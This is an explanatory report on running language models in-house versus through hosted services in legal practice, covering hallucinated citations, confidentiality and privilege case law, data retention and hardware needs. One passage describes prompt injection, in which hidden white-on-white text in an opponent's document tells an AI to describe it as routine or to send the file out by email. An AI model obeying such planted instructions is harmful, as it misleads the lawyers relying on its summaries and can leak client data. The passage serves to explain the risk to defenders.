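# Locally hosted language models in legal practice: confidentiality and reliability

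## What are local and hosted language models, and what does a lawyer owe the client and the court?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Lawyers and judges use these models to summarise documents, translate, draft letters and briefs, and look for legal authority. They usually use them over the internet, on a technology company's machines. Some law firms and courts instead run a model on their own hardware, so that no information about a client or case goes to an outsider.

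### How a model comes to write a false citation

Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone who has the numbers and a machine with enough memory to hold them can run the model. Models range from a few billion parameters to a few trillion.

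The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) states that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases. They produce the combination of words that the model predicts to be most likely, which is not always accurate. The guidance adds that the models' answers about the law often rely heavily on American and historic material, a drawback for the judges in England and Wales to whom it applies.

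*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation for why likely text is so often false about particulars. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for output that is false, or that its cited source does not support.) A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which it could work out a stranger's birthday. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

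They compare writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. They show that a model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when it judges, on a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. For arbitrary facts, this implies a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contained no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers use award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

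Kalai and colleagues do not discuss case law, but American case citations fit their account well. A citation consists of a case name, a volume number, the abbreviation of a reporter (a published series of decisions) and a page number. This format is rigid and repeated often, so a model learns it easily, but the volume and page numbers for a given case are arbitrary. A landmark case may appear in the training text thousands of times, while an obscure one may appear only once or never.

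Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give an example: "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The format is perfect, and there really is a decision at page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter. It is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

### Where the model runs

A local model runs on hardware the firm or court controls. A hosted model runs on a provider's machines, and the user reaches it over the internet. Several arrangements fall between the most exposed and the most closed.

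The consumer chatbot, a free or cheap account that anyone can open, is the option nearest to the provider. Judges in England and Wales are instructed to treat anything they type into one as "published to all the world", and to assume disclosure even with the chat history turned off. This rule is a precaution for judges and does not describe every company's terms.

A business account uses the same provider's machines, but under a contract that limits how long the provider keeps the text and what it may do with it. Judges in England and Wales have had something of this kind since at least April 2025. Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI* mentions Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a private tool, among the things the judiciary's guidance highlighted. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, point out that such contracts require legal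 review, an IT team and a budget for every query, and that many organisations can supply none of these. Sole practitioners are an obvious example.

A private cloud tenancy is one step further away. The firm rents a walled-off part of a cloud company's data centre, runs the model inside it, and sets its own rules for access and logging. Although the firm controls the software, the cloud company owns the machine, so this too counts as hosted.

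A model that runs on an in-house server is local. Hospitals, which face a similar problem with patient records, offer a good example of the hardware a large local model needs. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a Japanese university hospital that runs its model on a single server. The server has eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The three models the hospital considered took up between 595 and 756 gigabytes, and the hospital needed spare memory for each request that staff had open at the same time.

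Laptops and ordinary desktops are much more restrictive, and Alkiek and colleagues put the limit for consumer hardware at a few billion parameters. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) considered a moderately competent legal professional who keeps a small model on the device for privacy and uses it to summarise, translate and rephrase. They ran four models of about 8 billion parameters on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Memory limits explain the choice of size. At two bytes per parameter, 8 billion parameters need 16 gigabytes, and a model ten times larger would not fit without drastic compression. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of how models handle missing legal authority, uses models of the same size for the same reason. Many firms cannot use hosted models for much of their work because they cannot send client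 material to external services.

The last option is a machine with no network connection, which engineers call "air-gapped". *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) examines US government documents that an agency must review before releasing them to the public. Sending uncleared documents to an outside company is often legally or politically impossible, so the study used a 9-billion-parameter model small enough for an air-gapped machine with consumer hardware. Disconnecting a machine from the network closes a route by which text could leave and blocks access to online legal databases, but it doesn't change the model itself.

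### Open-weight does not mean local

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. People often loosely call these models "open source", but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves that term for fuller releases, because most developers who publish the weights withhold the training data and training software.

A firm needs a model's weights to run it on its own hardware. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are available only through a vendor's cloud, whereas models from the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax can run on internal hardware. A firm that wants an in-house model will therefore nearly always have to choose an open-weight one.

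An open-weight model is not necessarily hosted locally. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that open-weight models can be hosted privately, with no data returning to the developer. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested the clinical reasoning of DeepSeek V3.2 (685 billion parameters) and GLM 5 (744 billion) through online endpoints, although the weights of both were available to download. A lawyer who pastes a witness statement into DeepSeek's app is using an open-weight model but is also sending the statement to DeepSeek.

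The size of the largest open models also pushes users toward hosted services. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the largest open-weight release as of July 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 104 billion of them are active at any one moment, which saves computation, but the machine must still keep the rest readily accessible. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, more than the Japanese hospital's server can hold. Few law firms own a comparable server. A client who is told only that a firm uses "open" models therefore doesn't know where the documents go.

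### Retrieval

A model that answers from what it absorbed in training is answering from memory. The common remedy for its weakness on particulars is retrieval, which works in three steps:

1. Software searches a collection of documents for passages that bear on the question.
2. It passes the best matches to the model, together with the question.
3. The model writes its answer with those passages in front of it.

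Commercial legal research tools, such as those from Westlaw and Lexis, connect a hosted model to a large database of legal sources in this way. A firm can also build a local version over its own files or published law, but it then has to run in-house both the search software and the language model.

The search step can fail on its own. *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a legal question-answering system with both a cloud and an on-premises version. ("RAG", retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for the three steps.) The best proprietary search model put the right passage among its first five results for 96.1% of test questions. The best open model did so for 87.6%, and extra training on about 17,000 example pairs raised that to 91.6%. When the right passage is missing, the writing model has to answer from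 its training or from the wrong passage, and the answer may still read just as smoothly. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis of error also applies to models that search.

### Five ways for a citation to be wrong

The term "hallucinated citation" covers very different faults, which Liu and colleagues sorted into five kinds using real American court filings. An invented 300-volume series of law reports, Example Reports (Ex. Rep.), can illustrate the differences. *Harlow v. Pike* begins at page 200 of volume 41, and at page 207 the court holds that an employer must give "written notice before any search" of a worker's locker.

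| Kind of error | Invented example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | *Brandt v. Osei*, 977 Ex. Rep. 12 | There is no such case, and no volume 977. |
| Mismatched case name | *Dunmore v. Ashby*, 41 Ex. Rep. 200 | *Dunmore* exists elsewhere in the series, but this reference leads to *Harlow*. |
| Wrong page reference | *Harlow v. Pike*, 41 Ex. Rep. at 203, for the rule on notice | The rule is on page 207. |
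| Misquotation | *Harlow* requires "written warning before any search" | The opinion has "notice" where the brief has "warning". |
| Misrepresented holding | *Harlow* allows an employer to search lockers without notice | The court held the opposite. |

One citation can have several of these errors at once. A database lookup exposes a case that does not exist or a name that does not match, and "fabricated citation" refers to these two errors from here on. To catch the other three, someone has to open the opinion and read it. The errors also vary in seriousness, from a wrong page number that wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time to a misrepresented holding that could decide a motion.

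The distinction affects how to interpret hallucination statistics. When Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models hallucinate citations, they counted only non-existent and mismatched ones, and they call the result a conservative lower bound.

### What the lawyer owes

American lawyers owe their clients a duty of confidentiality, which most states base on Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's model rules, though the wording varies by state. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* forbids lawyers to "knowingly reveal" information relating to the representation of a client, with several exceptions, the first of which is the client's informed consent. It also requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to that information.

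The duty of confidentiality is broader than two doctrines it is easily confused with. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from being compelled as evidence. Work-product protection partly shields material a lawyer prepares for litigation from the other side. The duty of confidentiality also applies outside the courtroom and covers all information about the matter, whatever its source, so a lawyer can breach it by disclosing something that was never privileged.

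A lawyer owes the court candour. The D.C. Bar's comment on Rule 3.3 treats legal argument based on "a knowingly false representation of law" as dishonesty toward the tribunal. The word "knowingly" excludes lawyers who paste in a model's citations without checking them but honestly believe they are real, as the lawyers in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) at first appear to have done. The duty of competence helps to cover such cases. The American rules frame competence as a duty to the client, but a lack of it also wastes the time of a judge who searches for a case that does not exist. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says more directly that legal representatives are responsible for what they put before the court and have a professional obligation to ensure that it is accurate.

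These duties can conflict. Minnesota's commentary on confidentiality addresses a similar problem, though it doesn't mention AI. Under it, whether a lawyer's precautions are reasonable depends on the sensitivity of the information, the likelihood of disclosure, the cost and difficulty of the safeguard, and how much the safeguard interferes with representing the client. A small model on the firm's own machine is such a safeguard, so its effect on the lawyer's chances of getting the law right matters as well as its effect on confidentiality.

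## Does giving client material to a hosted model breach confidentiality or lose privilege?

Sending client material to a hosted model does not automatically breach the duty of confidentiality or lose privilege. Much depends on what the provider may do with the text, what the client has agreed to, and who entered the material and why. With a local model, no outside provider receives the text, but none of the professional guidance or court decisions discussed here requires one.

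### What the professional rules require

ABA Model Rule 1.6 allows a lawyer to disclose confidential client information if the client gives informed consent. It also allows disclosures that the work implicitly authorizes, such as conceding an undisputed fact in a negotiation.

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied this rule to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee worried most about "self-learning" tools, whose developers use what people type to train the model further. If a lawyer asks such a tool to polish a hospital's settlement offer, the figures could enter the next round of training and later appear in an answer to a stranger who asks what hospitals pay to settle such claims. According to Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, the committee concluded that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the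 representation into such a tool.

The committee applied the same reasoning to a self-learning tool that only one firm uses, because one client's secrets could appear in work for another. A firm that trains its own local model on client files therefore has the same problem, even though the files never leave the firm's systems.

General language in an engagement letter, such as "we may use artificial intelligence in your matter," is not enough for consent because it gives the client too little information to decide. The committee wanted the lawyer to explain why the tool is worth using, what kinds of information would go into it, and how other people might use that information against the client. The lawyer would need to tell the hospital that its settlement figures would go to a named company, that the company could train its models on them, and that a future claimant might benefit. Many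 clients would refuse, and the lawyer would then have to find another tool.

For tools that do not learn from their users, the committee left more to the lawyer, who has to weigh the risk for the particular client, task and tool, starting with the provider's terms of use and privacy policy. The same Katten note, as published on Mondaq, quotes the committee as saying that the risks "may change in ways that would alter our conclusion". State bars and courts treat ABA opinions as persuasive but are not bound by them.

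Other bodies take a similar position. Under the State Bar of California's guidance, which Katten quotes, lawyers must not enter confidential information into any tool that "lacks adequate confidentiality and security protections", and must anonymise what they do enter. The Oregon State Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-205 distinguishes tools that reuse what lawyers type from tools that do not. In England and Wales, the Bar Council's guidance of January 2024 warned barristers to be "extremely vigilant" with client data and public AI systems, according to *Digital strangers in litigation* (Goraya, Makhani and Nigam, 2025). The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, in its October 2025 guide, tells lawyers to keep client data out of generative tools unless suitable safeguards are in place.

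None of this guidance requires a firm to run its own model. A local model is one way to provide the required protection, and a contract with a provider is another.

### What happened in *Heppner*

Privilege matters when an opponent or a prosecutor demands to see the documents. The most cited American case on this point is *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a criminal case that Judge Jed Rakoff decided in the federal trial court in Manhattan.

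Bradley Heppner was a company executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on the arguments he might make in his defence. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he typed in some information he had learned from them and later shared the results with them. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and seized his devices and papers. These included about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude, all of which his lawyers claimed were privileged.

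Rakoff ruled for the government from the bench on 10 February 2026 and issued a written opinion a week later. He found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege, and perhaps all three:

- **A lawyer on the other end.** Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff wrote that this alone disposed of the claim.
- **Confidentiality.** Under the privacy policy that Heppner had accepted, as Rakoff read it, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena.
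- **The purpose of getting legal advice.** Rakoff called this "a closer call", because Heppner's lawyers said that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But he had done so on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything privileged, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

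The claim to work-product protection failed for a different reason. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting the lawyer's thinking, so it covers material that a lawyer prepares or asks someone else to prepare. Heppner's lawyers conceded that they had not asked for the reports. They also conceded that the reports did not reflect the defence strategy when Heppner wrote them, though they affected it later.

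### Does *Heppner* rule out hosted tools for lawyers?

Sellers of in-house servers cite the case as if it did. Some early commentary encouraged them, including National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), which came out on 13 February, four days before the court issued its written opinion.

The facts do not support so broad a reading. Heppner was a client acting alone, on a consumer account. An associate who puts a draft brief into a tool the firm has under contract differs from him in every respect that mattered to the ruling. Rakoff also wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent, whose involvement leaves the privilege intact. Several law firms have read the case narrowly for these reasons, including Venable in *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling*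 (2026) and McDermott in *Using AI without waiving privilege* (2026).

If Heppner had run an open-weight model on his own laptop, only the finding on confidentiality would have been different. The FBI took the documents from his home, not from Anthropic, so the agents would have had them anyway. The model would still not have been a lawyer, and his lawyers would still not have asked for the reports, so the work-product claim would have failed on the same ground. But keeping the reports confidential would have given him a better argument for privilege, though not necessarily a winning one. A client's private notes for a meeting with a lawyer can be privileged, and Rakoff refused to treat the reports as such notes because Heppner had first shared their contents with a third party.

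The narrow reading has weaknesses too. Rakoff wrote that the exchanges lacked confidentiality "not merely because" Heppner had communicated with a third-party platform, which suggests that the third party's involvement weighed against confidentiality even apart from the privacy policy. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* points out that the terms Rakoff relied on, which let the provider disclose text to regulators and others, may also appear in enterprise contracts. A firm that relies on its contract to distinguish itself from Heppner should check what that contract allows the provider to disclose.

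### The decisions that protected AI-assisted work

*Heppner* is one trial judge's decision and binds no other court. Five other American decisions from 2026 were more favorable to people who used a chatbot to prepare for litigation. Crowell (2026) keeps a tracker of such rulings, and *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) compares four of the five with *Heppner*.

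| Case | Who used the model | Ruling on work product |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal court, Michigan, 10 February) | An employee suing without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Morgan v. V2X* (federal court, Colorado, 30 March) | An employee suing without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate v. Legacy* (Texas Business Court, 3 June) | A company with lawyers | Protected, except for pages that were not genuine work product |
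| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York state trial court, 4 June) | A defendant without a lawyer | Protected |
| *Fontainebleau v. Boteach* (federal court, Florida, 21 October) | A defendant in a civil case | Possible, but the defendant must justify it document by document |

In *Warner*, the employer demanded everything about the plaintiff's use of AI in the lawsuit. She objected that the company "cannot discover what I think", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, and the judge agreed. A person gives up work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands, and the judge held that typing into ChatGPT did neither. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* quotes him as writing that AI programs are "tools, not persons". A contrary rule would strip protection from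 nearly everything people now write with software.

This reasoning is compatible with much of *Heppner*. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than work-product protection, because disclosure to almost any outsider, even a friendly one, can destroy it. The civil decisions concerned work product, so they do little to support a claim of attorney-client privilege over a chat with a consumer tool.

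Lee and colleagues go further and attribute the conflict mostly to different circumstances. They write that all the civil decisions they cover distinguish Heppner as a client who acted without his lawyers' knowledge. That cannot be true of *Warner*, which came out on the same day as Rakoff's oral ruling. There is also a real disagreement about whose thinking the doctrine protects. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and the Florida judge held that the federal civil rule can cover AI-assisted material that no lawyer asked for. Rakoff refused to follow an earlier New York decision to the same effect.

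The judges also disagree about privacy. In Colorado, Dominguez Braswell (2026) compared chatbots with email in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* The National Law Review quotes her as saying it is "entirely reasonable for a person to expect some privacy" in these tools, even when they know a company stores the conversation. Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* reports that the New York judge in *Assini* adopted her view that protection is not automatically waived when a provider collects data for training. Rakoff had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from similar terms.

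The people in these cases were all parties to the lawsuits, not lawyers using a firm's tool. A lawyer's own use should be safer. Notes that a lawyer prepares for a trial are central to work-product protection, even on Rakoff's narrow view, and putting them into a hosted model under a confidentiality agreement is unlikely to expose them to the other side. But this is an inference from the reasoning in these cases, and no court has yet ruled on those facts.

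### England and Australia

Privilege in English law also depends on confidentiality. Litigation privilege covers communications with third parties, such as expert witnesses, if their dominant purpose is litigation that is under way or reasonably in prospect. Goraya and colleagues argue that communications with a public chatbot cannot qualify, because the chatbot's terms deprive information of confidentiality as soon as someone uploads it. They think a tool under a strict contract might qualify as the firm's agent, like an interpreter, though they concede this is uncertain. All three work for TransPerfect Legal, a company that sells services to litigators.

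They use "private" to cover more than systems on a firm's own hardware. One of their two examples is Harvey, which the law firm A&O Shearman licenses from an outside company. The other is a suite of tools that Hogan Lovells built for itself. Their argument depends more on the contract and the separation of data than on who owns the machine.

Judges have given some support to the stricter view of public tools. Thomson Reuters' *Is your client's legal advice training AI?*, written for Australian lawyers, refers to judicial commentary that putting confidential material into an open-access system may place it in the public domain and lose privilege. It names no case and describes the law as unsettled. The commentary overstates what happens technically, since text typed into a chatbot goes to the provider's servers and does not appear on a public web page. The legal risk is still serious enough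 that a lawyer should not put a client's papers into such a system. Thomson Reuters recommends "closed system" tools and gives its own CoCounsel as the example.

### Orders that reach the provider

A court can order a provider to keep data that it promised to delete. This happened in the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from chats that users had chosen to delete, because the publishers wanted to look for evidence that the model reproduced their articles.

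The order covered free and paid consumer accounts and the Team plan that OpenAI sold to small businesses. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements provided for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing them. A small law firm paying for the Team plan could therefore have had its deleted chats preserved for a lawsuit in which it was not a party.

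OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties agreed to lift it, but logs it had already saved remained available for the case. The publishers also sought a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. In January 2026 the court found that users lacked substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI, and Rakoff relied on that ruling a month later in *Heppner*.

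Courts do not always let opponents obtain a user's material from the model's provider. In *Assini v Hayward*, the plaintiffs bypassed the self-represented defendant and subpoenaed OpenAI for everything in his ChatGPT account. Fischer (2026) quashed the subpoena. She could do so because someone objected, but a client may not always learn of a demand in time to object.

Courts outside the United States also have to worry that American authorities could obtain their data from an American provider. In 2013 American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft fought the demand up to the Supreme Court. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies within American jurisdiction to comply with valid orders for data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. A court in Zurich that uses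 an American company's hosted model therefore cannot avoid the Act by choosing a Swiss data centre.

Under the Act, American officials still need a warrant or other legal process to obtain foreign files, and a provider can sometimes object that compliance would break another country's law. American prosecutors are unlikely to be interested in a draft judgment in a Swiss tenancy dispute. The concern is more serious for a court hearing a case against the US government or about a suspect whom American investigators also want. A foreign court may also object on principle to another state's law governing access to its deliberations.

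### What a good contract can fix

Lawyers have trusted outside companies with client secrets for decades. The ABA's ethics committee approved unencrypted email for most purposes in 1999, and the New York State Bar's Opinion 842 allowed online storage of client files in 2010 if the lawyer took reasonable care to keep them confidential. Neither opinion required a firm to own the server. If a lawyer may keep a witness statement in a cloud folder, then letting the same company's machines summarise it under equally strict terms is arguably not a breach either.

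The comparison with cloud storage works well for confidentiality but less well for privilege. A privileged letter stays privileged in cloud storage because its status comes from the lawyer and client who wrote it. A conversation with a model is a new document, and a court will ask who wrote it and why. Rakoff made a related point in response to a comparison with online word processors, noting that their use is not intrinsically privileged either.

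A contract can deal with several of these problems. A ban on training removes the ABA committee's reason for demanding specific consent. A promise not to disclose text voluntarily, together with a short retention period, addresses much of what Rakoff found wrong with Heppner's consumer terms. Zero data retention goes further, because a provider cannot hand over conversations it never stored.

A contract between a firm and a provider cannot override a court order or the CLOUD Act. Zero retention also has exceptions, which vary by provider and service (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The firm usually has to rely on the provider's account of what happens on the provider's machines.

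Keeping no records can also cause trouble. Robinson describes a Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026 about companies under investigation. Under the memorandum, prosecutors should examine whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable and consider whether it kept other evidence of what its AI systems did. The memorandum creates no new legal duties and is not about privilege. But a lawyer who advises a corporate client to store nothing with its provider should now also advise it on what records to keep itself.

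### Documents that belong to the other side

In litigation, each side hands over confidential documents under a protective order, a court order that limits what the recipient may do with them. The client's consent does not lift those limits, because the confidential information belongs to the opponent.

Courts have started to address AI in these orders. In *Morgan*, the judge protected the plaintiff's own analysis but barred him from putting confidential material into a consumer AI tool unless a contract stopped the provider from training on the material or disclosing it. A hosted tool can meet that condition. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes an order in that case that barred "open-loop" AI tools for all discovery material and required secure "closed-loop" ones. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells cloud software for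 handling such documents and so has an interest in how lawyers understand "closed-loop".

*Airbnb v. Tillman*, which a federal magistrate judge in Kansas decided on 2 December 2026, is less favourable to hosted tools. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes the case. Alan Tillman, who was defending a trademark case without a lawyer, kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on his own hard drive and let Codex, an OpenAI program running on his desktop computer, open the folder when it worked on the case. The protective order required anyone who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to first certify in writing that they could delete the material from the tool, that unauthorised people could not reach it, and that the environment was secure.

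Tillman had not certified anything. He told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded," because the files had never left his drive. The judge held that giving the program access to the files amounted to submitting them. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the case altogether.

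Tillman stored his files locally but used a hosted model, through a ChatGPT account at the Business level or higher. He admitted that he still could not "independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". A large firm might be able to rely on written assurances from its provider. If Tillman had run a model on his own computer, he would still have needed to give the certificate, but he could have deleted every copy himself.

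## What does running the model in-house protect, and what does it leave exposed?

When a firm runs the model in-house, no model provider holds copies of the client's documents. The firm still has its own copies, and it takes on security work that a provider would otherwise do.

### Following one document

Suppose a lawyer uploads a witness statement to an assistant that the firm has built on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on text sent this way only if the customer agrees. But the statement, or something derived from it, can be stored in several places, by default for the periods below.

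| Copy | With OpenAI's model | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Log of prompts and answers, kept to detect abuse | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | No provider log, though the firm's server may keep its own |
| Uploaded file | Until the firm deletes it | No provider copy |
| Searchable index of the file's passages | Until 30 days after the firm deletes it | On the firm's server |
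| Saved conversation | Until the firm deletes it | On the firm's server |
| Cache of the model's intermediate calculations | Up to 24 hours, encrypted | In the firm's own hardware |
| The firm's original, emails and backups | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar 30-day limit for its API, with exceptions. Anthropic keeps text longest when an automated filter flags it as violating the company's usage policy. It stores those inputs and outputs for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. A criminal lawyer's files describe fraud and violence, so they seem more likely than most to be flagged by mistake.

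OpenAI also scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps possible matches for a person to review, even for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to report apparent cases. A lawyer who uploads evidence while defending someone accused of such an offence therefore cannot rely on a contract to keep OpenAI's staff from seeing it.

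A local model has no outside provider that could review the text or be ordered by a court to hand it over. An opponent or investigator who wants the lawyer's conversations with the model has to seek them from the firm, which then knows about the demand and can object. Either may still obtain the conversations, as the FBI obtained Bradley Heppner's by searching his home.

### An isolated system in a hospital

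The fullest public description of a locked-down local system comes from medicine. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how University Hospital Bonn built one that now serves more than 10,000 employees and handles patient records without removing names.

The hospital designed the system so that data could not get out even if an attacker was already inside. Staff reach a chat page over the hospital's internal network. The chat software and the model run on a second network with no route to the outside, and firewall rules on the server block outgoing traffic. The hospital allows narrow exceptions, such as a connection to the staff directory for checking logins. Automated tests try to reach public addresses from inside, and the system shuts down its own programs if a forbidden connection becomes possible.

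In July 2025, 22 radiologists used the system for a week, and its monitors detected no breach. One week is weak evidence of how well the design would withstand a determined attacker. The automated tests are more reassuring, because the hospital can repeat them after every software update.

The hospital's data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, the same period OpenAI keeps logs by default. Nowak and colleagues warn that "local deployment does not automatically equate to data security", since the chats and server logs now belong to the hospital, which has to decide who may see them.

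### What remains exposed

The most ordinary risk is that colleagues see information from files they are barred from reading. Law firms often act for clients with competing interests and use "ethical walls" to keep each team out of the other's files. A retrieval index contains passages copied from all the files it covers. If the software builds the index with an administrator's access and does not record who may read each passage, a search can return passages from the other side of a wall. An associate advising one bidder for a company could ask what buyers usually offer and receive an answer based on a rival bidder's file.

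To prevent this, the search software has to check the associate's permissions before it passes any text to the model. Telling the model to withhold confidential text is a poor substitute, because the model already has it. The Bonn pilot did not test this problem. Its login rules control who may use the system, and the radiologists worked from ready-made prompts rather than a search of the hospital's files.

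Chat histories can be more revealing than the documents, because they show which parts of a case worried the lawyer. Deleting a conversation from the screen does not remove it from existing backups. A firm needs a deletion schedule that covers both chat histories and backups, and a way to suspend it when a court orders the firm to preserve evidence.

Training a model on a firm's files creates a copy of their text inside the model, where it is harder to find. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new text, such as these files, by adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce that text. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered passages of training text word for word, especially unusual ones. An odd settlement figure in the files could be exposed in this way.

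The ABA's ethics committee had this danger in mind when it applied its consent rule to tools that only one firm uses. A firm cannot put an ethical wall inside a model's weights, and the only reliable way to remove one client's information from them is to retrain the model without that client's files. Retrieval is safer for client material because each file remains a separate document that the firm can restrict or delete.

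Running the model in-house does not prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document. An opponent could use white text on a white page to instruct any AI system to describe the document as routine. This can work because the model receives the lawyer's instructions and the document as one stream of text and has no reliable way to distinguish which parts to follow.

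Nowak and colleagues expect a lower risk from hidden instructions in a hospital, where a system that works only with internal databases reads trusted data. But a litigator reads documents that an adversary wrote or selected. Bonn's network rules would keep the model from sending the file to an outside address, though a hidden instruction could still distort a summary. If the firm lets the model send email, the instruction might also get the file out that way.

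The software around the model has flaws of its own. Bonn's list of threats includes:

- model files with hidden code that runs when the server loads them;
- open-source components that someone has tampered with;
- weaknesses in the chat page that let an attacker run commands;
- stolen passwords and encryption keys.

Hosted services also depend on open-source software, and a flaw in one such component exposed ChatGPT users' chat histories in March 2023 (Demir, Otal and Canbaz, 2025, *LegalGuardian*). But OpenAI has a security team to find and repair such flaws, while a ten-lawyer firm may have one part-time contractor. For that firm, an unpatched in-house server could well be less secure than a good provider's service.

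Some systems described as local also send requests to outside services. Nowak-Nova (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models as Components of Cognitive Computing architecture*, ran two Polish models on an Apple computer with 24 gigabytes of memory and asked them about property law. The models ran locally, but the system fetched web pages through Tavily, an internet search service. A search phrase containing a client's name and the word "insolvency" would reveal a lot even if no document left the building. Alkiek and colleagues note a similar leak in systems that pass hard questions from a small local model to a larger one in the cloud, and those questions may be the firm's most sensitive.

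### How much hardware a local model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits (half a byte).

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each of the 80 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. At two bytes per number, the sum is:

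80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token.

A context of 32,768 tokens, roughly 50 pages of English, takes about 11 gigabytes of memory. Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 8B stores lists of the same length in only 32 layers, so the same context takes about 4 gigabytes.

| Model | Weights | One 32,768-token context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 4 GB | 4 GB | 8 GB |
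| 8 billion parameters, 16 bits | 16 GB | 4 GB | 20 GB |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | 11 GB | 46 GB |
| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 140 GB | 11 GB | 151 GB |
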